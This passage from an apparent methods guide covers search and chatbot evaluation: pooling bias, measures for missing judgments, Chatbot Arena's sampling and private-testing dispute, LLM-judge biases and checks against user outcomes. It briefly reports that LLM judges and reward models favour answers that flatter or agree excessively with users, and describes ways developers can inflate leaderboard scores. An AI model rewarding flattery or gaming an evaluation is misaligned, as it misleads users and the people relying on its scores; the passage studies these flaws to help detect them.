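TREC's solution is pooling. For each topic, the organizers merge the top documents from every participating system, for example the first 100 from each, and assessors judge only this pool. As Sakai explains, researchers normally count all other documents as irrelevant.

A search engine built later may return good documents that no participant found, and it gets no credit for them. Suppose it ranks an unjudged document first, an irrelevant one second and a relevant one third, and assessors found no other relevant documents. Its average precision is 1/3. If the unjudged document is relevant, the correct score is (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83.

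Zobel (1998) tested how much this matters by treating each participating system as a newcomer. The test removes the documents that only that system contributed to the pool, then scores the system again. A large drop would mean that the collection is unfair to new systems. According to *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026), this work and Voorhees's from the same year established that TREC-style pools rank systems reliably even when some of those systems did not contribute.

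That conclusion may not hold for newer search engines. Nelson and colleagues ran a similar test on 11 systems, most of which use neural networks to compare the meanings of texts. They removed the unique contributions of a whole family of systems at a time, because a related system left in the pool would have found many of the same documents. On TREC-COVID, a biomedical collection, ten pairs of systems changed order, and the largest loss in nDCG was 0.055. Eight pairs changed order on a set of financial questions, one on a set of financial documents, and none on a set of general questions, where the families' results overlapped more. A pool is therefore fair to a new system only if that system finds mostly the same documents as the systems used to build the pool.

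### Measures that allow for gaps

Sakai proposed in 2007 to delete the unjudged documents from a ranking and score the condensed list that remains. For average precision this gives

AP′ = (1/R) Σ C(r′)/r′,

where R is the number of judged relevant documents for the topic, r′ is a document's rank in the condensed list, and C(r′) counts the relevant documents down to that rank. The sum covers only the relevant documents. In the example above, the relevant document moves from third place to second, and the score rises from 0.33 to 0.50.

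Buckley and Voorhees's 2004 measure, bpref (short for binary preference), penalizes a system for ranking documents judged irrelevant above documents judged relevant:

bpref = (1/R) Σ (1 − min(n, m)/m).

Here *n* is the number of judged irrelevant documents above a given relevant one, and *m* is the smaller of the topic's two totals, judged relevant documents and judged irrelevant documents. Sakai showed that bpref is equivalent to AP′ without the emphasis on the top of the list. If a topic has 500 judged documents of each kind, moving a relevant document from second place to first adds 0.002 to its term in the sum, the same as moving it from 100th to 99th. In AP′, the first move adds 0.5 and the second adds 0.0001.

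Inferred average precision (infAP) relies on assessors judging a random sample of the pool. For each judged relevant document, at rank *k*, it estimates the precision at that rank as

1/k + (d/k) × rel/(rel + irrel),

where *d* is the number of higher-ranked documents in the pool, and *rel* and *irrel* count the relevant and irrelevant ones among those that assessors judged. A small constant prevents division by zero. Suppose a relevant document is tenth, all nine documents above it are in the pool, and assessors judged three of the nine and found two relevant. The estimate is 1/10 + 9/10 × 2/3 = 0.70. Averaging these estimates over the judged relevant documents gives infAP.

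To test how robust a measure is to missing judgments, researchers delete a random share of the judgments, rank the systems again, and compute tau between the new and original rankings. Buckley and Voorhees found that the usual measures were not robust to large gaps and that bpref held up better. Sakai later found some condensed-list measures more robust than bpref. A measure that separates systems well is not necessarily more robust to gaps. Diaz and Ferraro (2022), in *Offline Retrieval Evaluation Without Evaluation Metrics*, compared pairs of rankings directly instead of scoring each one, which gave much higher discriminative power but the same robustness to missing judgments.

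Random deletion also doesn't reproduce the disadvantage of a newcomer, whose documents are much more likely to be unjudged than a participant's. Sakai found that standard measures tend to underrate newcomers, while condensed-list measures tend to overrate them because deleting their many unjudged documents moves the relevant ones up the ranking. Scoring a newcomer both ways is therefore useful, because if it beats an older system on both scores, missing judgments are a less likely explanation for its lead.

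### Gaps in preference data

In preference data, some pairs of models have few or no votes, and the votes cover only some of the prompts. If every vote compares a model with an old reference model, nobody has compared the new models with each other.

Dropping ties creates another gap. If people prefer the new version on 30% of prompts, the old one on 20%, and neither on the rest, the new version's win rate is 55% when a tie counts as half a win and 60% when ties are left out. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-based Chatbots* reports that an explicit model of ties fitted Chatbot Arena votes significantly better. Ties can also disappear when a site changes how it collects votes. Since May 2026, Arena has counted votes from ordinary chats that it turns into comparisons. It discards the comparisons where the visitor skips the vote, so there are no ties among the votes from this source.

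The Bradley-Terry model can estimate the result for a pair of AI models that nobody compared. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If they also prefer B to C 60% of the time, Bradley-Terry multiplies the odds and predicts that A beats C by 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. This works only if each AI model's strength is about the same against every opponent. If A is a coding specialist and the votes on A and B came mostly from coding prompts, the prediction can be badly wrong for other prompts.

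Uneven numbers of votes may also make rankings less accurate. University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that Bradley-Terry rankings were accurate only when comparisons were evenly distributed across models, and that Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, gave the most consistent results when they weren't. Requiring an even distribution seems too strict as a general rule. Having few votes widens a model's margin of error, but it shouldn't systematically favor or penalize the model unless those votes are unrepresentative.

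### Unequal sampling and private tests on Chatbot Arena

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million Arena comparisons and 243 models in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They acknowledge that several of them work at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena and competes with the developers they criticize.

They found that some models appeared far more often than others. A model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while one from the startup Reka took part in at most 3.3%. Arena's *Our Response* explains that the site deliberately shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. Arena also rejected the claim that open models received only 8.8% of the data, and put their share at 40.9%. Most of that disagreement is about definitions. Singh and colleagues estimated 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models that only publish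 their weights (the numbers a model learns in training), for a total of 38.6%.

Developers whose models appear more often also collect more prompts, which they can train on. In January 2025, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a small model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly. Arena replied, correctly, that no people vote on Arena-Hard, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with human voters. It does show that a developer can raise an LLM judge's score a great deal by training on similar prompts.

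The most serious charge was that developers could privately test several anonymous versions of a model and release only the best one, keeping the other scores secret. Singh and colleagues counted 27 versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. The count is approximate because they identified the developers by asking the models who had made them. Every score contains some luck, so the highest of several scores is on average too high, even if all the versions are equally good.

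To demonstrate this, they submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the margins of error overlap, and a 17-point gap is unremarkable when each score is uncertain by about 20 points. But a developer who could publish the higher of two such scores would gain about six points on average by luck.

The two sides disagree about how large this advantage becomes with more versions. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures for their simulation, about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another. Arena noted that the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena itself estimated an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. By a rough calculation, luck alone would add a similar amount.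 With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about six points, so the highest-scoring of 50 equally good versions will be about 14 points too high on average.

This part of the advantage shrinks as new votes accumulate, and disappears if the published score uses only new votes. Since September 2025, Arena has marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release. But if the versions really differ, the developer also gains by finding the one that Arena's voters like best, and new votes will not remove that gain. Arena considers this useful, because a benchmark should help people find the best model. Willison, a blogger, argued that it encourages developers to game the ranking, and that hiding the other scores deprives the public of information about how well those developers are doing.

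Arena denied that its policy was secret, and rules that LMSYS (2024) published that March did allow anonymous tests of unreleased models. But Arena's reply also promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, explicitly allows this, subject to the site's capacity.

The team in the example can make the same mistake without a leaderboard. Suppose it trains ten variants that are exactly as good as the old version and compares each with the old version on 500 prompts. Each win rate has a standard error of 2.2 points, so if the errors are independent, the best variant will seem about 3.4 points better than the old version on average. That is more than the largest real improvement the team expects, which is three points. The team should choose the variant on one set of prompts and measure the improvement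 on another.

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models, they changed the mix of tasks halfway through and retired one model at the same time. The final ranking differed from the one in which all four stayed active. In another simulation, they limited which of seven models were compared with each other, and the lower four came out in the wrong order. The simulations show that retiring models can distort a ranking, but they don't show that it had distorted Arena's. Arena now publishes a list of retired models.

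### Weight each vote by its chance of being collected

When the team knows how likely each comparison was to receive a vote, it can correct for uneven sampling. Suppose it has 1,000 prompts, 700 easy and 300 hard. People prefer the new model on 50% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, so the true figure is

0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 70% = 56%.

The team expects to learn more from hard prompts, so it collects votes on 150 of them and only 70 easy ones. The new model wins 105 of the hard comparisons and 35 of the easy ones, or 64% of the 220 total. The 64% overstates the new model's advantage because hard prompts make up 68% of the votes but only 30% of the prompts.

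The correction is to divide each vote by its probability of being collected. An easy prompt had a 10% chance, so each vote on one counts ten times. A hard prompt had a 50% chance, so each vote on one counts twice. The weighted result is

(35 × 10 + 105 × 2) / (70 × 10 + 150 × 2) = 560/1,000 = 56%.

Weighting removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise, because a few votes on easy prompts represent a large group. Here the 220 votes give an estimate about as precise as 131 votes on randomly chosen prompts would. Oversampling hard prompts makes sense if the team wants to study them separately, but in this example it is a poor way to estimate the overall preference.

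Weighting can't help with comparisons that had no chance of being judged. If the team had collected no votes on easy prompts, the data would contain nothing about them. Similarly, a retired model on Chatbot Arena gets no votes on new kinds of prompts. Arena says that its reweighting keeps scores unbiased however often it shows each model, and LMArena's published software includes reweighting for models with fewer comparisons. But this corrects only for choices the site makes itself. Visitors decide whether to vote, and if they vote more often when one answer is obviously bad, the site doesn't know the probabilities it would need to correct for that.

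When the team doesn't know why judgments are missing, it can still calculate the lowest and highest possible results. Suppose raters skip 10% of the comparisons and prefer the new version in 53% of the rest. If they would have preferred the old version in every skipped comparison, the true figure is 0.9 × 53% = 47.7%. If they would always have preferred the new one, it is 57.7%. This range includes 50%, so the skipped comparisons could change which version wins. The team can narrow the range by asking other raters to judge a random sample of them.

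### Leave out models and thin the votes

Developers can run a close equivalent of Zobel's test on a metric they fitted or adjusted using human votes, such as a reward model. They can remove all votes on one family of models, refit the metric, and check whether it still ranks that family correctly. If the family drops several places, the metric will probably misrank other unfamiliar models too. Leaving out only one model is a weaker test if the data still contain votes on closely related models.

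For a metric that needs no fitting, the team can leave out one model at a time to see whether the result depends on it. The invented judge's tau of 0.73 rises to 0.80 without any one of A, B, D or E, and falls to 0.60 without either C or F. No single model is responsible for the result, but with so few models, each one makes a noticeable difference.

The team should also delete some of the human votes at random, say half, recompute the human ranking and the judge's tau, and repeat this a few hundred times. If tau varies widely, there are too few human votes to test the judge. The team can also delete all the votes on one pair of models, A and C, to test whether the Bradley-Terry model can predict the result from the remaining votes. If it predicts that A beats C 69% of the time, but the deleted votes give 55%, with a margin of error of a few points, the team shouldn't rely on the Bradley-Terry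 model for pairs that nobody compared.

### Filling the gaps with an LLM judge

LLM judges are so cheap that a team can use one for everything people did not judge. Nelson and colleagues at JPMorganChase did this for search. Whenever they added a search system, GPT-4.1 judged only the documents that no earlier system had returned. For a news service, they compared 62 configurations this way with 766,350 judgments, at a cost of about $800. Judging each configuration separately would have taken nearly five times as many judgments. The saving would be much smaller for chatbots, since judgments of their answers can rarely be reused.

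They report that filling the pool removed all 19 ranking errors from their test with missing families. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test appears to treat the ranking from GPT-4.1's own labels for the full pool as correct. If so, restoring the deleted labels was bound to reproduce that ranking.

The comparison with human labels is more informative. GPT-4.1's labels ordered 78% of system pairs by nDCG the same way as human labels on TREC-COVID, and 89 to 91% on the other three datasets. Specialists made TREC-COVID's human labels, which were by far the most complete, with about 1,300 relevant documents per query compared with one to three in the other datasets. Nelson and colleagues excuse disagreements on pairs where the human ranking is uncertain, and argue that GPT-4.1's labels then preserve 97% of the orderings. But this calculation is too generous because it still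 counts agreements on equally uncertain pairs in GPT-4.1's favor.

They also describe the bias in the resulting scores as roughly uniform across systems. On TREC-COVID the average bias was close to zero, but GPT-4.1's labels lowered one system's nDCG by 17.5% and raised another's by 8.5%, which is enough to reorder similar systems. Mixing human and machine labels could also give a new system an unfair advantage if people judged the old systems' results and a more lenient LLM judged the new system's.

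Machine-filled judgments cause a worse problem when the judge that fills the gaps is also the metric under test. Suppose the team's judge agrees with people on 70% of comparisons, and people have voted on only 40% of them. If the team fills in the rest with the judge's own verdicts and then measures agreement on the whole set, it gets

0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 100% = 88%.

The additional 18 points come only from the judge agreeing with itself. Thomas and colleagues compare this circularity to having an assessor rank the documents for a query, then using the same assessor's labels to conclude that the ranking is good.

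Using another company's model to fill the gaps helps less than one might expect, because LLM judges can make the same mistakes and so agree with each other more than with people. Nelson and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the whole TREC-COVID pool. Its labels put 89% of system pairs in the same order as GPT-4.1's, while GPT-4.1 and the specialists agreed on 78%.

The team should test its judge only on comparisons with human votes, and keep verdicts filled in by a machine out of the human reference. It also needs to collect human votes on a random sample of the comparisons nobody voted on. A judge that does well on the comparisons people chose to vote on may do worse on the rest, especially if people skipped those because they were difficult.

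## Change one thing at a time and see whether the metric responds correctly

A metric can agree with people for the wrong reason. Suppose people prefer the careful answers in the team's data, which also tend to be long, neatly formatted and confident. A judge that responds only to length will then agree with people on most pairs, until a new version of the model writes long answers that are no more careful. Thomas and colleagues describe the same problem in search, where a relevance metric may agree with users' clicks only because both are higher for results with the right words in the title.

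The team can find the reason by changing one property of an answer and checking whether the verdict changes as it should. More votes on ordinary answers won't reveal it, because those answers differ in many ways at once.

### Build pairs with a known winner

It is often easier to tell which of two answers is better than how good either one is. A news search engine, for example, may have a policy of treating a newer version of a story as better than an older one. Nobody can improve a system at will, so Thomas and colleagues make it worse on purpose, which they call a controlled degradation. At Microsoft they have degraded a web search engine's spelling correction, synonym handling and click data to test relevance labels. With chatbots that answer from retrieved documents, they have removed sources and changed the style of the text.

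The team can do this with its own model's answers:

1. Collect 200 prompts, each with an answer that a person has checked.
2. Have a writer, human or LLM, make copies with one, two and four added factual errors. Make other sets with a missing source or an off-topic paragraph.
3. Have the same writer reword the original without damaging it, because rewriting can change the style as well.
4. Check by hand that the copies contain the intended defect and no other.
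5. Have the judge compare each copy with the reworded original, in both orders, and plot how often the original wins.

Suppose the invented judge gives these results, with a tie counting as half a win:

| Factual errors added | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wins | 56% | 71% | 93% |

With 200 pairs, the margin of error is up to seven points, so the judge may not be detecting single errors at all. If the team had tested only answers with four errors each, the judge would have looked excellent. This matters because two successive versions of the team's model are more likely to differ by an occasional error than by four per answer. The three sets take 1,200 verdicts, which cost between $12 and $60.

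*DHP Benchmark* (2024) already varied the size of the defect, testing LLM judges with damage that ranged from changed characters to altered sentences. The type of defect matters too. In *VibeVideoBench* (2026), an LLM judge graded videos with deliberate defects, 15 for each type. Its reports identified each type of picture defect in all 15 of its videos and a silent stretch in seven, but never mentioned a delay between sound and picture. Some praised the synchronization. Re-encoding a clean video raised its score by 0.12 points, so a drop of that size after a defect would be weak evidence that the judge had detected it.

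Judges with similar accuracy on ordinary data can differ in how well they detect defects. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation*, Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026) had LLMs predict whether programs from a coding contest would pass. Claude and Gemini had AUCs of 0.70 and 0.77, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The researchers then put single bugs into working programs and compared how the judges responded to the bugs and to harmless edits. Claude was clearly better at detecting the bugs, with an AUC of 0.84 to Gemini's 0.75.

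The source of the defects also affects the result. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026), a tool for auditing LLM judges, uses one LLM to write altered texts and another to check them. Replacing the LLM that wrote the altered texts changed the judges' detection rates by 7.5 percentage points on average. A detection rate therefore applies to the particular defects tested, so the team should include real mistakes from its own model's past answers.

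### Make changes that should not matter

The judge's verdict should stay the same when the team swaps the order of the answers, changes the layout or reorders the judge's instructions. LLM judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the input is the same, so the team needs to rerun the unaltered pairs for comparison.

Hassell and colleagues changed one thing at a time when they had DeepSeek-V4-Flash grade chatbot conversations from 1 to 10. Repeating the same request changed 4.0% of the grades by more than one point, while reordering the grading criteria changed 15.9% by that much. One conversation's average grade fell from 9.5 to 2.0.

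A judge can also pass these tests because it responds to very little, as a judge that gave every answer a 7 would. On the same conversations, the small model Gemma 3 4B changed its grade after fewer than 3% of the irrelevant edits, the best result of three judges. But it was also the least accurate, and it lowered its grade for only about half of the answers that Hassell and colleagues had made worse.

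*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, showing each pair in both orders. On average, the judges chose the first answer both times in 15.0% of cases and the second answer both times in 4.2%. The small model Qwen2.5-7B chose the first answer both times in 45.7% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no such bias, and GPT-5 slightly favored the second answer.

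*Judging the Judges* reports almost no order bias in any of five judges, but it tested them on pairs of identical answers, where a tie is obviously right. *PRIMEAPE* tested one of the same judges, Llama 3.3 70B, on pairs of different answers, showing each pair in both orders. The judge chose whichever answer came first both times in 14.5% of cases, and whichever came second in 1.5%. The two studies also used different instructions, but identical answers are probably too easy a test. The team's rule of counting conflicting verdicts as ties keeps order from favoring either version, but it produces more ties and makes small differences harder to detect.

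*Judging the Judges* compared answers with the same content in plain prose and in markdown, which adds headings, lists and bold type. It scored each judge's bias as the share of pairs in which the judge preferred markdown minus the share in which it preferred prose. The score was 0.10 for GPT-4o and between 0.40 and 0.76 for the other four judges. Bias toward answers padded to about 2.8 times their length, calculated the same way, was 0.44 for Llama, 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. All five judges usually preferred a complete answer to one that had been cut short, so a general preference for shorter text doesn't explain Claude's result.

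The team should also test answers that combine a defect with a more attractive appearance, because testing each property alone would not show how the two interact. If the judge prefers a correct answer to a copy with two errors 71% of the time, but only 45% of the time once the copy is also longer and has headings, then appearance can outweigh accuracy.

### Check that people agree about the right answer

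These tests require the tester to know which answer should win. That is possible with a false date or a missing source, but not with humor, warmth, literary style or the right amount of detail. Thomas and colleagues warn that when the target is subjective, a valid metric may not favor the answer that a constructed example was designed to favor. They still find such examples useful, but treat them as silver or bronze judgments rather than gold.

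In *AD4EDU* (October 2026), Psychias and Gao show how far people can depart from a reasonable rule. They studied audio descriptions, which tell blind and low-vision students what is on screen during a lecture. They wrote a standard of 45 rules, largely from professional guidelines, and built 250 pairs of descriptions in which one followed the standard and the other broke it in one way. An LLM judge given the standard picked a winner in 72% of the pairs, and 88.3% of those choices were right.

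Four blind and low-vision raters then compared the descriptions in these pairs and 150 others. The judge's scores for whether a description named what the lecturer was pointing at agreed with 89.1% of the raters' choices on pairs that differed in this respect. Its scores for length agreed with only 16.5%. The judge correctly penalized descriptions that were too long for the pause in the lecture, but the raters preferred them.

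The raters heard each description on its own, so a long one never covered the lecturer's voice, and they may not have fully accounted for that drawback. They also agreed little with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.14). The study still shows that a metric can do well on a controlled test and go against some preferences of the people it is for, but it doesn't show that students want long descriptions in a real lecture.

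The remedy is to have people judge a sample of the constructed pairs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for five features: length, lists, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon and vagueness pairs. LLM judges chose the answer that agreed excessively with the user about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. But the reward models' strong preference for lists mostly matched people's, conflicting on only about 15% of pairs.

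Removing a preference that people share makes a metric worse. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models to resist all of these features, average conflict with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but conflict over lists rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. In *Judging the Judges*, by contrast, two people preferred markdown in only 57% of 30 pairs, while four of the judges preferred it in 73 to 97%. The team can't infer what its own users like from either result.

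### When people want the longer answer

A metric's preference for long answers is a bias only to the extent that it exceeds the preference of the people it stands for. Mikhailov and colleagues found that their judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, while people chose it in 60.2% of the same comparisons. When rating overall quality, the judges showed no excess preference if the lengths differed by less than 25%, but an excess of 9.1 percentage points if one answer was at least twice as long as the other. Padding may not be the only cause, since long answers usually differ in content too. If the team's new version gives answers about as long as the old one's, length bias is unlikely to decide the result.

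Preference may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to medical cases were systematically longer but no better on the qualities that matter for safety. A metric that accurately reproduced those preferences would be a misleading measure of safety.

### The length correction in AlpacaEval

The best-known attempt to remove a bias from a finished metric is the 2024 length correction in AlpacaEval. Dubois and colleagues model the probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer as

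P = logistic(θ + φ × tanh(d/s) + ψγ),

where logistic(*x*) is 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). Here θ is the tested model's advantage over the reference model, *d* is the difference in length, *s* is the standard deviation of that difference, and γ is the difficulty of the prompt. The coefficients φ and ψ give the effects of length and difficulty. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length matters less. Setting *d* to zero gives the corrected win rate.

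The correction made the metric much harder to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues told one version of GPT-4 to be detailed instead of concise, its uncorrected win rate rose from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its corrected rate rose only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also moved an older GPT-4 with short answers up 20 places in the ranking and several open models with long answers down eight. The Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase was not quite significant (p = 0.07). In the close-pair results described earlier, the corrected version did no better than the original for gaps under two points.

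The regression can separate a model's quality from its answer length only if the lengths vary enough. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check this. If a new version's answers are always about 50% longer than the old version's, the data contain no evidence about how the new version would do at equal length.

The length correction can also be exploited. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a model's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the reference model's and about as long. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the correction treated the losses as an effect of length and raised it to 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length effect reduced this to 12.2%.

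A more basic assumption is that answers should be compared as if they were equally long. Users receive them at their actual length and may want the extra detail. Suppose the judge gives the team's new version a win rate of 56%, which is 0.24 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), and a regression shows that its longer answers add 0.30. Ignoring differences between prompts, the corrected figure is 0.24 − 0.30 = −0.06, or a win rate of 48.5%, and the team would keep the old version. But if the same regression on human votes shows that length adds 0.20 for people, the judge overvalues length by only 0.10. Subtracting only that excess leaves 0.14, or 53.5%, and the team would choose the new version. The team should therefore estimate the length effect for both people and the judge on the same pairs before correcting the metric.

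### Agreement among judges

Developers sometimes use a second or third LLM judge to check the first, but this helps less than it seems to if all of them respond to the same surface features. In *PRIMEAPE*, the five best judges agreed more with each other (kappa of 0.46) than with people (0.28). On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and people gave a different one. A majority vote of the five was slightly less accurate than the best single judge.

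Reading the judges' explanations doesn't expose these errors either. Human readers inferred the judge's verdict from 87% of the explanations for wrong verdicts, and the correct verdict from only 2%. Each human label came from a single annotator, though another person reviewed it, so some of the "wrong" verdicts may be defensible.

*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, March 2026) tested whether AI judges still agree when they first write about the subject and set their own criteria. Three judges (Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) scored answers to 100 writing tasks. In a second round, each judge first wrote down relevant knowledge about the field and its own likely biases, then drew up scoring criteria. The average correlation between the judges' scores fell from 0.64 to 0.43 for answers from one model and from 0.67 to 0.53 for answers from another.

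One task asked for an investor presentation for a Chinese education startup. The answer projected rapid growth from for-profit school tutoring, which China had banned in 2021. In the first round, Gemini gave the answer 9.9 and Claude gave it 9.3. In the second round, Claude lowered its score to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, but Gemini's score stayed at 9.9.

Song and colleagues conclude that the judges originally agreed largely because of fluency, formatting and a confident tone. The example supports this, but the 21 to 34% drop is weaker evidence because the judges also began to use different criteria. In a further test on the first model's answers, scores from judges with independent criteria correlated at only 0.22, and giving the judges the same five headings raised this to 0.54. Agreement also rose in education and academic writing, where professional standards are clearer. The study included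 no human scores, so we cannot tell from it which round was more accurate.

To answer that question more directly, an expert could write two versions of the presentation that differ only in whether the business is legal. If a judge scores both versions equally, it has missed the flaw, even if many other judges agree with it.

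## Check the metric against what happens to users

Controlled tests show what changes the judge's scores, and human labels show whether its choices match people's. Neither shows whether users are better off with the version the judge scores higher. Someone may choose the more confident of two answers about tax, feel satisfied with it, and then file the wrong form.

### Preference, satisfaction and success

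The team might want its judge to predict which of two answers a person prefers, how satisfied they are with an answer, or whether they accomplish what they set out to do. Preference is relative, so a person can prefer a bad answer if the other one is worse. Satisfaction concerns a single answer, but it depends on what the person expected and how much of the answer they can check. Thomas and colleagues point out that users can be satisfied with incorrect answers and dissatisfied with correct ones. Whether users accomplish their goal is usually closest to what the developer cares about, but it also depends on their skill and effort.

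A standard measure can correlate only weakly with one of these targets, user satisfaction. In *The Relationship between IR Effectiveness Measures and User Satisfaction* (Al-Maskari, Sanderson and Clough, 2007), 26 people each did four Google searches, graded the first ten pages, and rated their satisfaction with the accuracy, coverage and ranking of the results. The plain sum of the grades correlated with the three satisfaction ratings at 0.60 to 0.79, while nDCG correlated with them at only 0.10 to 0.26.

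The cause was the division in the nDCG formula. Only ten pages had grades, so the "best possible ordering" was a rearrangement of the same ten pages. Ten marginal pages could therefore score a perfect 1, as could ten highly relevant ones. The score measured how well Google had ordered the pages but not how good they were. The sum also had an advantage, since the same people supplied the grades and the satisfaction ratings. Still, a win rate has a similar limitation. A new version can beat the old one on 60% of prompts whether users are delighted with both or annoyed by both.

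### Better scores without better performance

Search researchers long assumed that people would do better with a search engine that scored higher on a test collection. *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?* (Hersh, Turpin and colleagues, 2000) tested this with two formulas for ranking documents. On topics from earlier years, the newer formula had 81% higher average precision than the older one. Then 12 librarians and 12 graduate students each searched for information on six new topics, three with each formula, with 20 minutes per topic. One task was to find as many countries as possible that import Cuban sugar.

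People found 39% of the known answers with the newer formula and 33% with the older one. The difference was not significant (p = 0.23), and all of it came from the Cuban sugar topic. On a topic about declining birth rates, the newer formula's average precision was four times the older one's, but people did no better with it.

Hersh and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of evaluation do not give the same results, but they had too little data to support that conclusion. On these six topics, the newer formula improved both average precision and the searchers' results by 18%. The experiment is compatible with no benefit to users, but also with a benefit as large as the gain in average precision.

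But later experiments added to the doubts. *The Good and the Bad System* (Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues, 2008) describes two of them. In 2001, Turpin and Hersh had 24 people answer factual questions using search engines with average precision of 0.27 and 0.35, and found no significant difference in how many questions they answered. In 2005, Allan and colleagues gave 33 people artificial result lists of varying quality for 45 topics. People found more facts with better lists, but mainly when the lists improved from poor to fair or from good to nearly perfect. Improving them from fair to good made no significant difference.

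Turpin and Scholer (2006), in *User Performance Versus Precision Measures For Simple Search Tasks*, chose tasks that should have favored precision measures. Thirty people searched for 50 topics using result lists that the researchers had built to have an average precision between 55% and 95%. Average precision had no significant relationship with the time people needed to find one relevant document, and only a weak one with the number they found in five minutes. Whether the first result was relevant had a significant but weak relationship with speed.

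### Large differences do help users

Al-Maskari and colleagues then got a clearer result with a different design. A search engine that is good on average can be poor on a particular topic, so they chose the best and the worst of three engines separately for each of 56 topics. Fifty-six students searched on eight topics each, half with the better engine and half with the worse one. They had seven minutes per topic to save as many relevant documents as they could.

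With the better engine, the students saved 3.4 relevant documents per topic instead of 2.2, found the first one sooner and entered fewer queries. The researchers sorted the topics by the gap in average precision between the two engines and divided them into four groups of 14. Each table cell lists the worse engine first, and an asterisk marks a significant difference between users of the two engines.

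| Gap between the engines | Average precision | Relevant documents saved | Satisfaction (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 0.05, 0.47 | 3.16, 5.00* | 2.21, 2.35 |
| Second largest | 0.04, 0.19 | 2.18, 4.08* | 2.20, 2.70* |
| Third largest | 0.07, 0.12 | 1.87, 2.49* | 1.72, 2.31* |
| Smallest | 0.02, 0.03 | 1.61, 1.98 | 2.04, 2.29 |

The advantage in documents saved shrank as the gap between the engines narrowed, and it was no longer significant in the last group. Satisfaction didn't follow this pattern and barely rose on the 14 topics where the engines differed most. A team that measured only satisfaction on those topics could have missed a large improvement in what people achieved.

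Some of the agreement between scores and performance was built into the experiment, because the researchers used TREC's relevance assessments both to compute average precision and to decide which saved documents counted. When they counted every document the students considered relevant, students still found more with the better engine across the 56 topics as a whole (5.3 documents against 4.0), but the difference was not significant in groups of 14.

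The best predictor of users' performance depended on the outcome. The number of relevant documents saved correlated most strongly with precision over the first 200 results (0.62), while the time to the first relevant document correlated most strongly with precision over the first ten (−0.43). Average precision correlated less strongly with both outcomes (0.42 and −0.29), although it was among the most stable measures in Buckley and Voorhees's tests. Stability across queries is therefore a poor reason to assume that a measure predicts what users achieve.

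### What people choose when they see both lists

In *Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?*, Sanderson, Paramita and colleagues (2010) showed people two result lists side by side and asked which was better, instead of timing them at work. They recruited 296 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and the whole study cost just under $60. They selected 79 pairs of lists from 30 topics and 19 TREC runs. The two lists in each pair had equal numbers of relevant documents in the top ten, so that they would be similar.

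Many of the queries had several possible meanings, so the researchers gave people one specific need at a time, which produced 250 comparisons. People preferred the list with the higher nDCG in 65% of the 247 comparisons where the scores differed, preferred the other list in 27%, and had no overall preference in 9%. Three other measures matched people's preferences about equally well. Agreement was 70% when the difference in nDCG was large and 62% when it was small, but that gap could be due to chance.

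Much of the agreement came from easy cases. When one list had nothing relevant in its top ten, people agreed with nDCG 72% of the time. When both lists had something relevant, agreement fell to 58%. Precision over the top ten did little better than chance in these cases, with people agreeing with it in 49% of comparisons and disagreeing in 42%. The measures predicted preferences, but far from perfectly, and Sanderson and colleagues stress that a preference for one list doesn't show that people would be more satisfied or find what they need.

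### Interleaving

People who know that they are in an experiment may choose differently from people with a real need. Radlinski and Craswell avoided this problem by comparing the measures with the clicks of ordinary users, using a method called interleaving. It combines the results of two ranking programs into one list, in the same way that two captains pick teams for a friendly game:

1. A coin toss decides which program picks first.
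2. That program adds its highest-ranked result to the list, and the other program adds its highest-ranked result that is not yet there.
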